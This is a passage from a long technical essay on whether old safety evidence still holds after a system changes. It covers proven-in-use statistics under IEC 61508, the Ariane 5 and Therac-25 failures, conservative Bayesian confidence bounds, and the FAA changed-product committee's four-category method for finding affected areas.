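|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

Suppose a company has 200 identical pressure shutdown units and each has to act twice a year, making 400 demands a year. Without any failures, the company would have enough demands for SIL 2 in nine months, for SIL 3 in seven and a half years, and for SIL 4 in 75 years. One failure would raise the SIL 4 requirement from 30,000 demands to about 47,000, assuming the company leaves the unit as it is instead of fixing the fault. Given these figures, the 2016 specification's restriction to SIL 1 and 2 looks sensible.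 Engineers who use the new edition to claim higher levels will need ten times as much failure-free operation for SIL 3 as for SIL 2, and a hundred times as much for SIL 4, or other evidence to make up the difference.

### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumed that demands are independent. A component satisfies this assumption if it carries nothing over from one demand to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood write that some nuclear protection systems satisfy it because they return to the same starting state after each action. A controller that stores recent temperatures can also satisfy it if the controller resets at definite points and the engineer counts all the readings between two resets as a single input.

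It also assumed that the probability of failure stays constant. For software, that probability depends on the mix of inputs, so Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the new use must present exactly the same inputs as the old one, in the same proportions. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode, in which it shows its internal data to a technician and stops doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches it into this mode. The maker's records would leave out maintenance sessions as irrelevant. If the new plant occasionally produces that combination, the program will keep failing there, even though its inputs otherwise match the record.

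The environment can matter even when nobody thinks of it as an input. In another of their examples, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals in its software and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working. No amount of failure-free use in places with good GPS reception would have revealed this weakness.

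The last assumption is that somebody noticed every failure. If operators notice only half of them, 30,000 demands with no recorded failures put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of noticeable failures, and so two in 10,000 on the rate of all failures. One failure can also hide another, for example when an upstream fault keeps the safety function from receiving the signal it would have mishandled.

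### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than SIL 4. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil transport airplanes is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and each airplane has many.

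"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) models what somebody with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under this model, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. For an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must first have run for a billion hours without failure.

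An observer who already has good reason to trust a program can accept less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that earlier trust. In one example, a company needs even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The company has to more or less believe the program meets that target before the test starts.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence for such a belief and found each too weak. If all we know about a development method is that it has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, the expected chance that it will do so next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next program falls short is still one in twelve. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Finding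 and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. In test data from one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

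They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers also can't directly measure how often versions fail together in a very reliable system. If it happened once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

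Neither paper claims that such reliability is impossible. According to Littlewood and Strigini, telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Those statistics came from many switches already in service, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to install the first one.

Whether such testing is feasible also depends on how often the system has to act. For a flight control computer that takes ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take more than a million years. For a system that takes one input a day, if engineers can run each test in a tenth of a second, testing to the same failure rate would take only 1.3 years. They warn that real systems of this kind usually take longer to test, but an emergency shutdown is still a much better candidate for this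 sort of evidence than an autopilot because it has to act far less often.

British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, avoid the problem by ruling out the assumption that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant's designers must get any further safety from separate protection. The civil aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters found no trustworthy method of estimating them. It relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice falls far short of showing that the software meets the requirement. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

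### Does the method work for software at all?

Butler and Finelli argue that software failures can be treated as random because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and some of them trigger a fault. The probability of failure is the chance that the next input is one of these. This answers the common objection that software is either correct or incorrect, since it doesn't wear out and does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. It also means that a change of users or surroundings can make a record of safe use poor evidence, even if the program hasn't changed.

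The objection that most software retains information from earlier inputs is harder to answer. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, more than three times what the table requires. An operating system doesn't reset between tasks, so everything from start-up to shutdown counts as one input. That exact sequence will almost certainly never happen again, and the new use can't have the same mix of inputs as the old. They see no practical way to justify the claim. The IEC's 2016 specification also warns that hidden internal states can make software behave differently even when the recorded conditions are the same.

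Companies make claims like this. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a proposal to use certain software in new power reactors on the grounds that it had run for four or five decades with no failures. Fifty years of continuous running at one installation is about 438,000 hours, which would be enough for SIL 1 but far too little for SIL 2, even if every assumption held. Hours from other installations would count only if their conditions also matched those of a new reactor.

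Defenders accept most of this and reserve the method for cases where its assumptions hold. Ladkin and Littlewood think statistical evaluation should be routine for software that performs safety functions, although they know of very few cases where anyone has done it properly. They add that engineers usually need to study the program's design as well. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and he thinks engineers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

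His argument is convincing for a shutdown function that resets after every demand. A company could follow every recommended development practice and still have a function that fails once in 500 demands when its SIL allows only one failure in 1,000. That function would fail about six times in 3,000 realistic test demands.

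## How much of a safety record survives a change?

Suppose a pressure shutdown unit has handled 3,000 demands without a failure, and its maker then fixes a bug in the software. Under IEC 61508, the maker can no longer claim that the unit is proven in use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) points out that the standard accepts an operating record only for an identical system in identical conditions. The maker may be able to keep much of its other evidence, such as design reviews and tests of single modules, if it can work out what the fix affects.

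Engineers call this work an impact analysis. The 61508 Association (2023) restates the requirements in a guide for assessors. Nobody may modify released software without an authorised request that gives the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it could affect. The engineers then identify every affected module and decide which tests to repeat. If the change affects safety, they return to "an appropriate phase" of development. exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis* advises going back to the earliest phase the change applies to. Engineers would return to the requirements for a fix that alters what the software is supposed to do, but might return only to the code to correct a mistyped constant.

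Assessors also look for a fresh validation of the complete system and for regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. The new edition of the software part adds requirements on regression testing, according to Genorma. Regression tests partly guard against a bad impact analysis, because they exercise modules that the engineers thought the change had not affected. How much validation the maker has to repeat depends on the safety integrity level.

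A company carries out this procedure when it modifies software, but it might not think to do so when it moves unchanged software to a different machine.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to software in the units that measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one as a backup, and their software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

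Before launch, each unit aligns itself by calculating which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. Engineers had designed it this way more than ten years earlier so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked well.

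While it ran, the alignment function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that maximum. The software responded by shutting down its processor, as the specification required. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

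The designers had added the backup to guard against random hardware failures. It did not protect against a design fault because it ran the same program on the same input.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three alone, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, after reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin. That reasoning held for the horizontal-speed variable on an Ariane 4 flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it.

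The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

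More Ariane 4 flights would have given the engineers no evidence about that risk on Ariane 5, because the number could never reach the limit on Ariane 4's flight path.

### The Therac-25

Old software can also become dangerous when engineers remove a safeguard against its faults. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

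AECL had developed two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company. Both were versions of older machines that hospitals had used without a computer. The software added convenience, but safety still depended on hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam in an unsafe state. AECL based the Therac-25's software on the Therac-6's and borrowed some routines from the Therac-20. It relied more on software for safety in the new machine and decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks.

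One of the faults occurred when an operator edited a prescription quickly. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets after the operator entered a prescription. If the operator changed the type or energy of the beam during those seconds, the screen showed the correction but part of the software kept the old values. Two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses this way in the spring of 1986.

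Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. He had noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students arrived, and then stopped tripping for months. The students were editing prescriptions in unusual ways and triggering the same bug. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

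The Therac-20's software had been failing for years, but the machine had no recorded injuries and people had seen only blown fuses. Its good record depended on both the software and the interlocks, and AECL carried over only part of that combination to the Therac-25. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines, so the company's description of the new machine was incomplete.

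AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. The manager later told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even if all those hours were free of failures and typical of hospital work, the failure-free formula would support only a claim that the failure rate was below about one in 900 hours. The FDA required only a premarket notification (510(k)) before AECL could sell the machine.

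Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 accidents as unusual in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. Ariane 5 is closer to the usual pattern. AECL eventually redesigned the Therac-25 to add hardware safeguards against software errors. Thirty years later, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that where companies still use such backups, software now often controls them, which removes some of the independence that protected patients on the Therac-20.

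### A ceiling on what old data can guarantee

Given cases like these, IEC 61508's rule against counting the old record looks sensible. Salako and colleagues nevertheless think it reasonable to object that the rule is too severe. A small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to decide how much less.

A simple calculation gives a lower limit. The shutdown unit's 3,000 clean demands give its maker 95 percent confidence that the old version fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Suppose the maker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the bug fix made this record irrelevant. If the record still applies, the maker has its 95 percent. If it doesn't, the record offers no support at all, and the worst case is that the new version certainly misses the target. The guaranteed confidence is then:

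0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855

Collecting more data on the old version raises only the 0.95:

| Clean demands on the old version | Confidence if the record applies | Guaranteed confidence after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | 85.5% |
| 4,600 | 99% | 89.1% |
| 6,900 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

If there is a 10 percent chance that the old record is irrelevant to the new version, the guarantee can never pass 90 percent, however long the old version runs. The maker would do better to reduce its doubt about the change. Cutting the chance of irrelevance to 2 percent would give a guarantee of 93.1 percent after 3,000 failure-free demands on the old version. The maker could also test the new version, where 3,000 failure-free demands would give 95 percent without the old record.

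The calculation treats statistical confidence as a probability, which some statisticians would object to. It also gives a guaranteed minimum rather than a forecast, since the new version may be safe even if the old record has no bearing on it. The maker needs other evidence to show that it is.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Regulators often accept a new system because they believe it is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much weight that belief deserves. Its typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its safety protection system with one built to the same requirements. The paper makes the same assumptions about demands as the failure-free formula, and adds that an assessor has some confidence, c, that the new system's probability of failure is no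 higher than the old one's.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to state how likely every possible failure probability is, which few people can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the few beliefs the assessor can defend and finds the worst result consistent with them.

The simplest case is one where the assessor knows the old system's failure probability exactly. Call it p. If the new system is no worse, its failure probability is at most p. If it is worse, it could in principle fail every time. The average can therefore be as high as:

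c × p + (1 − c) × 1

If we are 90 percent confident that a modified system is no worse than the old one, which fails once in 10,000 demands, and we assume that it otherwise fails on every demand, its probability of failure on a given demand is at most just over one in ten. That figure would still be one in ten if the old system never failed, because nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent doubt about the change.

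A system that fails every time is easy to spot, so even a short test of the new system helps a great deal. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the formula's worst case falls from one failure in ten demands to about 1.4 in 10,000. This relies on test demands that resemble those in service. A single realistic simulation would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5. Rare inputs are harder to cover. Hospitals had used the Therac-25 since 1983, apparently without incident, before the first known overdose in 1985.

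The researchers also warn against using the odds for the old system as the starting point for the new one. Even if the new system is certainly no worse, this can be far too optimistic once test results arrive. Imagine an old alarm that has a 90 percent chance of being faultless and a 10 percent chance of failing on half its demands. Its replacement is faultless if the old alarm is, and otherwise fails on one demand in 100. The replacement then passes 20 tests. An assessor who starts from the old alarm's odds will conclude that the bad case is almost impossible, because an alarm that fails half the time would hardly ever pass 20 tests, and will calculate an expected failure rate of about one in 19 million. But the replacement's bad case is milder and therefore harder for the tests to rule out. An alarm that fails once in 100 demands passes 20 tests about 82 percent of the time, so the correct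 figure is about one in 1,200.

This argument depends on the grounds for confidence that the modified system is no worse than the original. Salako and colleagues give several possible grounds. A company may have removed known defects and changed nothing else, added an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action, or used development methods with a better track record. Each leaves some doubt, because bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and a good process sometimes produces a poor product. They suggest estimating the doubt from how often similar changes have made things worse, which assumes that someone has recorded the outcomes of those changes.

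### When the surroundings change

The same method applies when a system stays the same but moves to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. In the paper's invented figures, 14 percent of traffic scenarios are difficult in the colder months and 9 percent in the warmer ones, so an assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer months. The assessor also starts out 80 percent sure, for each period, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in the warmer months.

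With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, and then it levels off. The winter record raises confidence about as much as 120 more clean summer scenarios would, so in this example an old winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new summer one. The level it reaches depends on all the starting assumptions, so it is partly a coincidence that it is close to the 90 percent ceiling for the shutdown unit.

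The car's software does not change in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites other work that addresses changed vehicles. In that work, driving before a change strengthens the case that the changed vehicle is safe when it has been driven little since, provided the assessor already has some confidence that the software is free of faults.

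### Building confidence in stages

A company often can't collect enough evidence before launch to justify using a product for its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a way around this, using the Airbus A320 as an example. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the A320 series had made more than 62 million by 2014. Regulators could not have predicted safe operation over all of them, but they only needed confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft would be flying. The record from those months would then help support the next six, when the fleet would be larger.

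Conservative Bayesian reasoning shows how far each stage can go. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the software has no fault that could cause a failure, and that it has made 1,000 clean flights. The worst possibility is that any fault it does have is rare enough to have escaped those flights but common enough to cause a failure soon. Even on that assumption, the chance of completing the next 1,000 flights without a failure is at least 97 percent. For the next 10,000 flights it is at least 93 percent, and for tens of millions the minimum falls back to the original 90 percent. If the next 1,000 flights go well, the record is 2,000 flights long, and the chance of completing 2,000 more without a failure is again at least 97 percent. An airline could therefore double its total number of flights at each stage and keep the same 97 percent minimum for that stage.

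*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a formal method for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator expands in stages as the guaranteed chance of safe operation improves. The method limits how many people are exposed to a hidden fault, but the fault may still go unnoticed until an accident. The 737 MAX first crashed 19 months after certification.

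It also assumes that the product stays the same from one stage to the next. If an operator installs new software after 50,000 clean flights, none of those flights were on the new version, so doubt about the change applies to the whole record. The operator can limit that doubt to a few aircraft by installing the new version on them first, but it then has to wait for them to build up a record.

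## Can anyone tell in advance how far a change spreads?

In the calculation for the shutdown unit, the maker gained more by reducing its doubt about the bug fix from 10 percent to 2 percent than it could have by collecting any amount of extra data on the old version. Its engineers can reduce that doubt by working out what the fix affects, and they have to do so before the new version has a record of its own.

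The claim that an infusion pump sounds an alarm when a line is blocked may depend on the current its motor draws, the limit stored in its software and the loudness of its speaker. A change reaches everything that behaves differently, or is exposed to different conditions, because of it. Old evidence for a safety claim remains valid only if the change reaches nothing the claim depends on and the operating conditions have not changed.

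Locality of change is the assumption that a change affects a limited part of the product and that engineers can identify that part without repeating all the tests. One of these claims can be true when the other is false. Suppose a product passed 100 tests that took a day each, and a change affects only 10 of the results. If engineers need 20 days to find out which 10, the whole process takes 30 days instead of 100. If they need 95 days, it takes 105, so repeating every test would have been faster, even though the change still affects only 10 results.

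A change can also spread widely and still be easy to trace. A new type of engine alters most of an airplane's performance results, and everybody on the project knows this from the start. However, little of the old evidence can be reused.

### Where the three systems depend on locality

Under the FAA's rule, the old evidence still covers any area that a change doesn't affect. The manufacturer must therefore draw the boundary of the affected area correctly for that evidence to apply. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee describes drawing this boundary as historically one of the most contentious parts of the process.

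The FDA relies on locality most when a company modifies its own device and decides for itself that the old clearance still covers it. The agency also relies on locality to some extent when it compares a device with a competitor's predicate. If a knee implant differs from its predicate only in its coating, reviewers can concentrate on the questions the coating raises and assume that it doesn't affect the rest of the implant.

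IEC 61508 does not allow an operating record to carry over to a modified component, so a proven-in-use argument does not rely on the assumption that a change stays local. But a maker relies on that assumption when it reuses design reviews and module tests after an impact analysis. So does a plant that installs an unmodified component in new surroundings, because its engineers have to assume that the new surroundings will not affect the component in ways the old ones did not.

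### What keeps a change local

Engineers have good reason to expect a change to have only local effects in many products, because they design for it. In a structure, force travels through connected parts along a load path, which engineers can calculate and check with instruments. A heavier galley puts more load on its own fittings and on the floor beams under them. The extra load then spreads over more of the fuselage until it is too small to matter.

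Defined interfaces do a similar job for equipment. An interface specification lists what one part may pass to another, such as a range of voltages or a message format. A supplier can redesign the inside of a radio, and if everything that leaves its connectors stays within the specification, the connected equipment meets the same conditions as before. A change can still spread through effects that nobody listed, such as heat, vibration or electrical noise. The pump's alarm, for example, used the motor current, but the list of changed parts did not show that connection.

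Without special measures, a fault in one program can overwrite the memory of another. Partitioning prevents this by giving each program its own region of memory and its own share of processor time, which other programs can't use. A fault in the cabin lighting program then can't corrupt the navigation program's memory or take its processor time. Partitioning does not protect a program from a wrong value that arrives by a permitted route, as happened when the first Ariane 5 rocket steered using diagnostic data from a guidance unit.

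Engineers can also work backwards from failure conditions, such as loss of control, by listing the systems that could contribute to each one. If a changed part contributes to none of these conditions, the old failure analyses still hold. In its 2024 report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee used this method to check the list of affected areas. In its example, adding winglets to an airplane alters how it flies, so engineers have to adjust the autopilot. The analysis for loss of control involves the autopilot, the air data system and the electrical generators. The committee concludes that only the autopilot is affected, because the winglets don't change the other two physically or functionally. This check can find a system missing from the list of changes, but only if the engineers have identified the right failure conditions.

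### Reusing avionics modules

Older airliners typically had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share the same computers, with each function in its own partition. Under DO-297, guidance that the standards body RTCA published in 2005, a regulator can accept such a system in stages, starting with a module such as a computer or an operating system, then the combination of modules and programs, and finally the installation in a particular aircraft. A company that wants to use the same module in another aircraft can cite the earlier acceptance instead of proving the module's own properties again.

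Acceptance of a module does not by itself permit a company to install it. The company also has to show that the new aircraft stays within the module's stated limits, such as those on temperature, configuration and demands on the processor. It has to test how the module works with the others too, because no module's own evidence covers the combination. If the supplier later revises the module, each company that uses it has to work out what the revision affects in its own aircraft.

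Sharing also creates new ways for a change to spread. The chairs of the rulemaking committee noted in 2024 that manufacturers had extensively integrated systems that were once independent. In one of the committee's later examples, a manufacturer adds a wireless access point to an aircraft. The security assessment then covers any older flight-critical component on the same data bus, because an attacker might reach it through the new device.

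### The four-category method

In July 2026 the committee proposed a method for finding affected areas and recommended that the FAA add it to its guidance. The manufacturer breaks the aircraft down and puts every component, function and characteristic into one of four categories:

- **Directly affected:** the manufacturer is changing it on purpose.
- **Indirectly affected:** the manufacturer is leaving it alone, but the loads, airflow, environment or use it experiences have clearly changed.
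- **Undetermined:** engineers can't yet tell whether its conditions have changed.
- **Unaffected:** its conditions are the same, so the original proof remains valid.

The manufacturer has to show again that anything directly or indirectly affected meets the rules. It has to investigate each undetermined area, by calculation or test, until it can place the area in one of the other categories. The FAA has to agree before such an area counts as unaffected. If the manufacturer doesn't investigate, or the result is inconclusive, the area counts as indirectly affected. The final certification plan can't contain any undetermined areas.

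This default is the most useful part of the proposal. A manufacturer that doesn't know whether a change affects an area has to produce new proof, whereas under a looser procedure it might have left the area off the list. The committee overstates the method's rigour when it calls it deterministic and contrasts it with subjective judgement. An engineer still has to judge whether conditions have "clearly" changed, and an area that nobody thinks to doubt will be classed as unaffected.

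### A new wing

The committee's main example is a transport airplane that gets a wing of a different shape. The whole wing structure is directly affected. The part of the fuselage that the wing attaches to is indirectly affected, because the new wing puts different loads on it. The fuselage further forward and further back is undetermined, since those loads might or might not spread that far.

To find out how far the effects of a new wing spread, the manufacturer can model the structure on a computer or fly the airplane with strain gauges, small sensors that measure how much the metal stretches. Pilots fly a set of manoeuvres, and engineers compare the readings along the fuselage with those from the airplane with the old wing. If the readings near the tail match, that part of the fuselage is unaffected and its old proof still applies. If they differ, the manufacturer adds that section to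 the affected area and checks further along until the readings match.

A survey like this lets engineers find how far the change spreads with much less work than proving the strength of the whole fuselage again. It does require comparable readings from the old airplane, and a decision about what counts as a match, because no two flights give exactly the same readings. The committee refers to "measurable" deviations, so a manufacturer with more sensitive gauges would end up with a larger affected area. A stated tolerance would solve this, but the example doesn't include one.

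### What old data can still prove

Suppose the survey shows that the load near the tail has risen by 4 percent, and the original strength test went 15 percent beyond the old load. The old test covers the new load, so the manufacturer needn't break another fuselage. Under the proposal, it may cite the old test as proof for the modified design, but it can't call the area unaffected, because the load has changed.

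This matters because the latest rules normally apply to the area affected by a significant change, and they may cover something the old test never measured. If a comfortable margin were enough for an area to count as unaffected, a manufacturer could use old data to avoid both a test and a newer rule. The FAA had already told the committee that extrapolating from old data does not make an affected area unaffected.

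The committee's longest example departs from this principle. A helicopter gets a fourth main rotor blade, a taller rotor mast and a higher maximum weight. Six areas start out as undetermined, including the strength of the airframe and the range of rotor speeds. The committee says five of them become unaffected if existing margins cover the change, even though the conditions may well have changed. For example, a heavier helicopter can land harder on the same airframe, and under the committee's own rule that makes the airframe affected, whatever margin it has. The FAA would need to correct the example before publishing it, or manufacturers could cite it against the rule it is meant to illustrate.

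The same helicopter shows that a mechanical change can spread to software. Its autopilot computers and actuators stay the same, but the aircraft responds differently to them with four blades, so engineers have to adjust the software settings. This creates a new version, and the manufacturer has to show that it developed that version to the latest standards.

### A new cockpit alert

The affected area can extend beyond a change's physical effects, because some rules concern an entire system or the entire aircraft. If a manufacturer replaces one cockpit display, a search for physical effects might stop at the display, its bracket and its wiring. But the rule on system safety covers what happens when equipment fails, and a failed display could mislead the crew or disturb other systems.

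The committee therefore wants manufacturers to extend the area using what it calls technical consistency criteria. Each criterion gives engineers something to trace, depending on the purpose of the rule:

| Subject of the rule | What engineers trace | How the area grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and damage | The load path | From a new cargo door to the main structural parts that share its load |
| System safety | The systems behind a failure, and equipment in the same space | From one component to everything that contributes to the same failure, and to its neighbours |
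| Lightning | The electrical path to the airframe | From a new part along the whole path |
| Bird strike | The path of the bird | From the part it hits to others in its way |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker's possible routes | From a new connection to older equipment on the same network |
| Crew and alerts | Workload in realistic situations | From one alert to the whole cockpit |

Suppose a manufacturer adds an alert for a failing hydraulic pump. The software change is small, and the wiring stays the same. But the alert might sound during an engine fire, when the pilots already have several warnings to deal with. It might use a tone they associate with a different fault, or make them look away from their instruments at a bad moment. These effects all depend on the pilots, so engineers can't find them by examining the equipment.

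Adding an alert puts in question the claim that a crew can fly the airplane safely in an emergency. That claim depends on everything the crew has to notice and do, so the affected area has to include the crew's whole task as well as the alert. The committee wants the manufacturer to assess the whole cockpit and make sure that the new alert neither reduces the crew's awareness of the situation nor overloads them in an emergency. This kind of assessment would have mattered for the 737 MAX, where the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off several warnings at once.

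The area can still only grow so far. If a manufacturer upgrades the entire flight deck and has to reassess its displays under the latest safety rule, it doesn't have to reassess the mechanism that raises and lowers the landing gear, because that mechanism doesn't affect how the displays work or fail. The assessment would include the display of the gear's position.

### When checking costs as much as testing

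The committee admits that in many complex systems a manufacturer can't prove that conditions are unchanged "without essentially repeating the full demonstration of compliance itself". In those cases, the area counts as affected.

Crew workload on the helicopter is an example, and the only undetermined area of the six that the committee expects to become affected whatever the margins. To learn whether the new rotor makes the helicopter harder to fly, the manufacturer must have pilots fly it in normal and degraded conditions and assess their workload. That is probably the same evaluation it would need to meet the rule on minimum crew. The old result might well still be right, but the manufacturer can't find that out with less work than it would take to get a new one.

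So in the cockpit, one part of the locality assumption can hold without the other. The new rotor or the new alert may have only a small effect on the crew, but nobody can easily confirm this, whereas engineers can use strain gauges to find where the effects of a change in a fuselage end. The default keeps the method safe in such cases, but it gives up the savings that reuse was supposed to bring. This will probably happen more often as manufacturers connect more systems to one another.

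The manufacturer also has to propose which rules will apply early in a project, but the committee's 2024 report acknowledges that engineers can identify all the effects in detail only once the design is fairly mature. It recommends repeating the search as the design develops. If engineers find an indirect effect late, the manufacturer has to prove more after it has settled the schedule and budget. This is expensive, so the manufacturer has some incentive to describe the effect as minor.

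### Should cost limit the search?

The industry members of the committee first tried to control these costs by making the affected area depend on cost. They argued in 2024 that a small change to a highly integrated system can bring in rules that apply to the whole aircraft, and that applying those rules everywhere may not be practical. They said the effort should be in proportion to the change and the safety gained, because otherwise a manufacturer might have to prove again the safety of equipment that its change barely affects, for no real benefit.

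They suggested that the manufacturer rate how much safety the newer rule adds, how much of that benefit this design would gain, and how much work the new proof and any redesign would take, then set the size of the affected area accordingly. In the winglet example, a fatigue rule applies to all the airplane's main structural parts. The committee rated the benefit as medium, the impact of the change as high and full compliance as "not practical", and reduced the affected area for this rule to the wing spar, the main beam inside the wing. Yet in the same example, the winglet also increases the loads on the wing's skins.

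According to the committee, the International Authorities Working Group rejected this approach in August 2025 because it mixed two separate questions. A manufacturer must first establish what the change affects, considering only whether physical or operating conditions have changed. It may then ask for an exception because meeting the latest rule would be impractical or would add nothing material to safety.

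The authorities are right about the order. The cost of testing a wing skin doesn't change the load it carries, so cost can't be a reason to call the skin unaffected. The order also matters in practice. If the manufacturer asks for an exception, the skin stays on the list of affected areas, the FAA sees the cost argument, and the manufacturer still has to show that the skin meets an earlier rule under its new load. If the manufacturer instead shrinks the affected area to leave the skin out, the old proof still counts and nobody has to look at the skin again.

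The committee accepted the criticism and moved the argument about proportion into its proposed definition of "impractical", which would cover work that goes beyond the scope of the intended change without a proportionate gain in safety. The manufacturer would still have to show that the design is adequately safe. Of the committee's 23 voting members, 22 returned ballots on the 2026 report. None opposed it, although six, including Boeing, attached comments or exceptions. Companies that would have to use the method are therefore willing to accept it in principle.

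Their agreement may depend on the exception for impracticality remaining in place. The working group has also proposed abolishing it, as the committee noted in 2024. Without it, a manufacturer facing a disproportionate cost would have fewer legitimate ways to raise the problem and a stronger reason to argue that its change had not spread far.

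## Which earlier version should a change be measured against?

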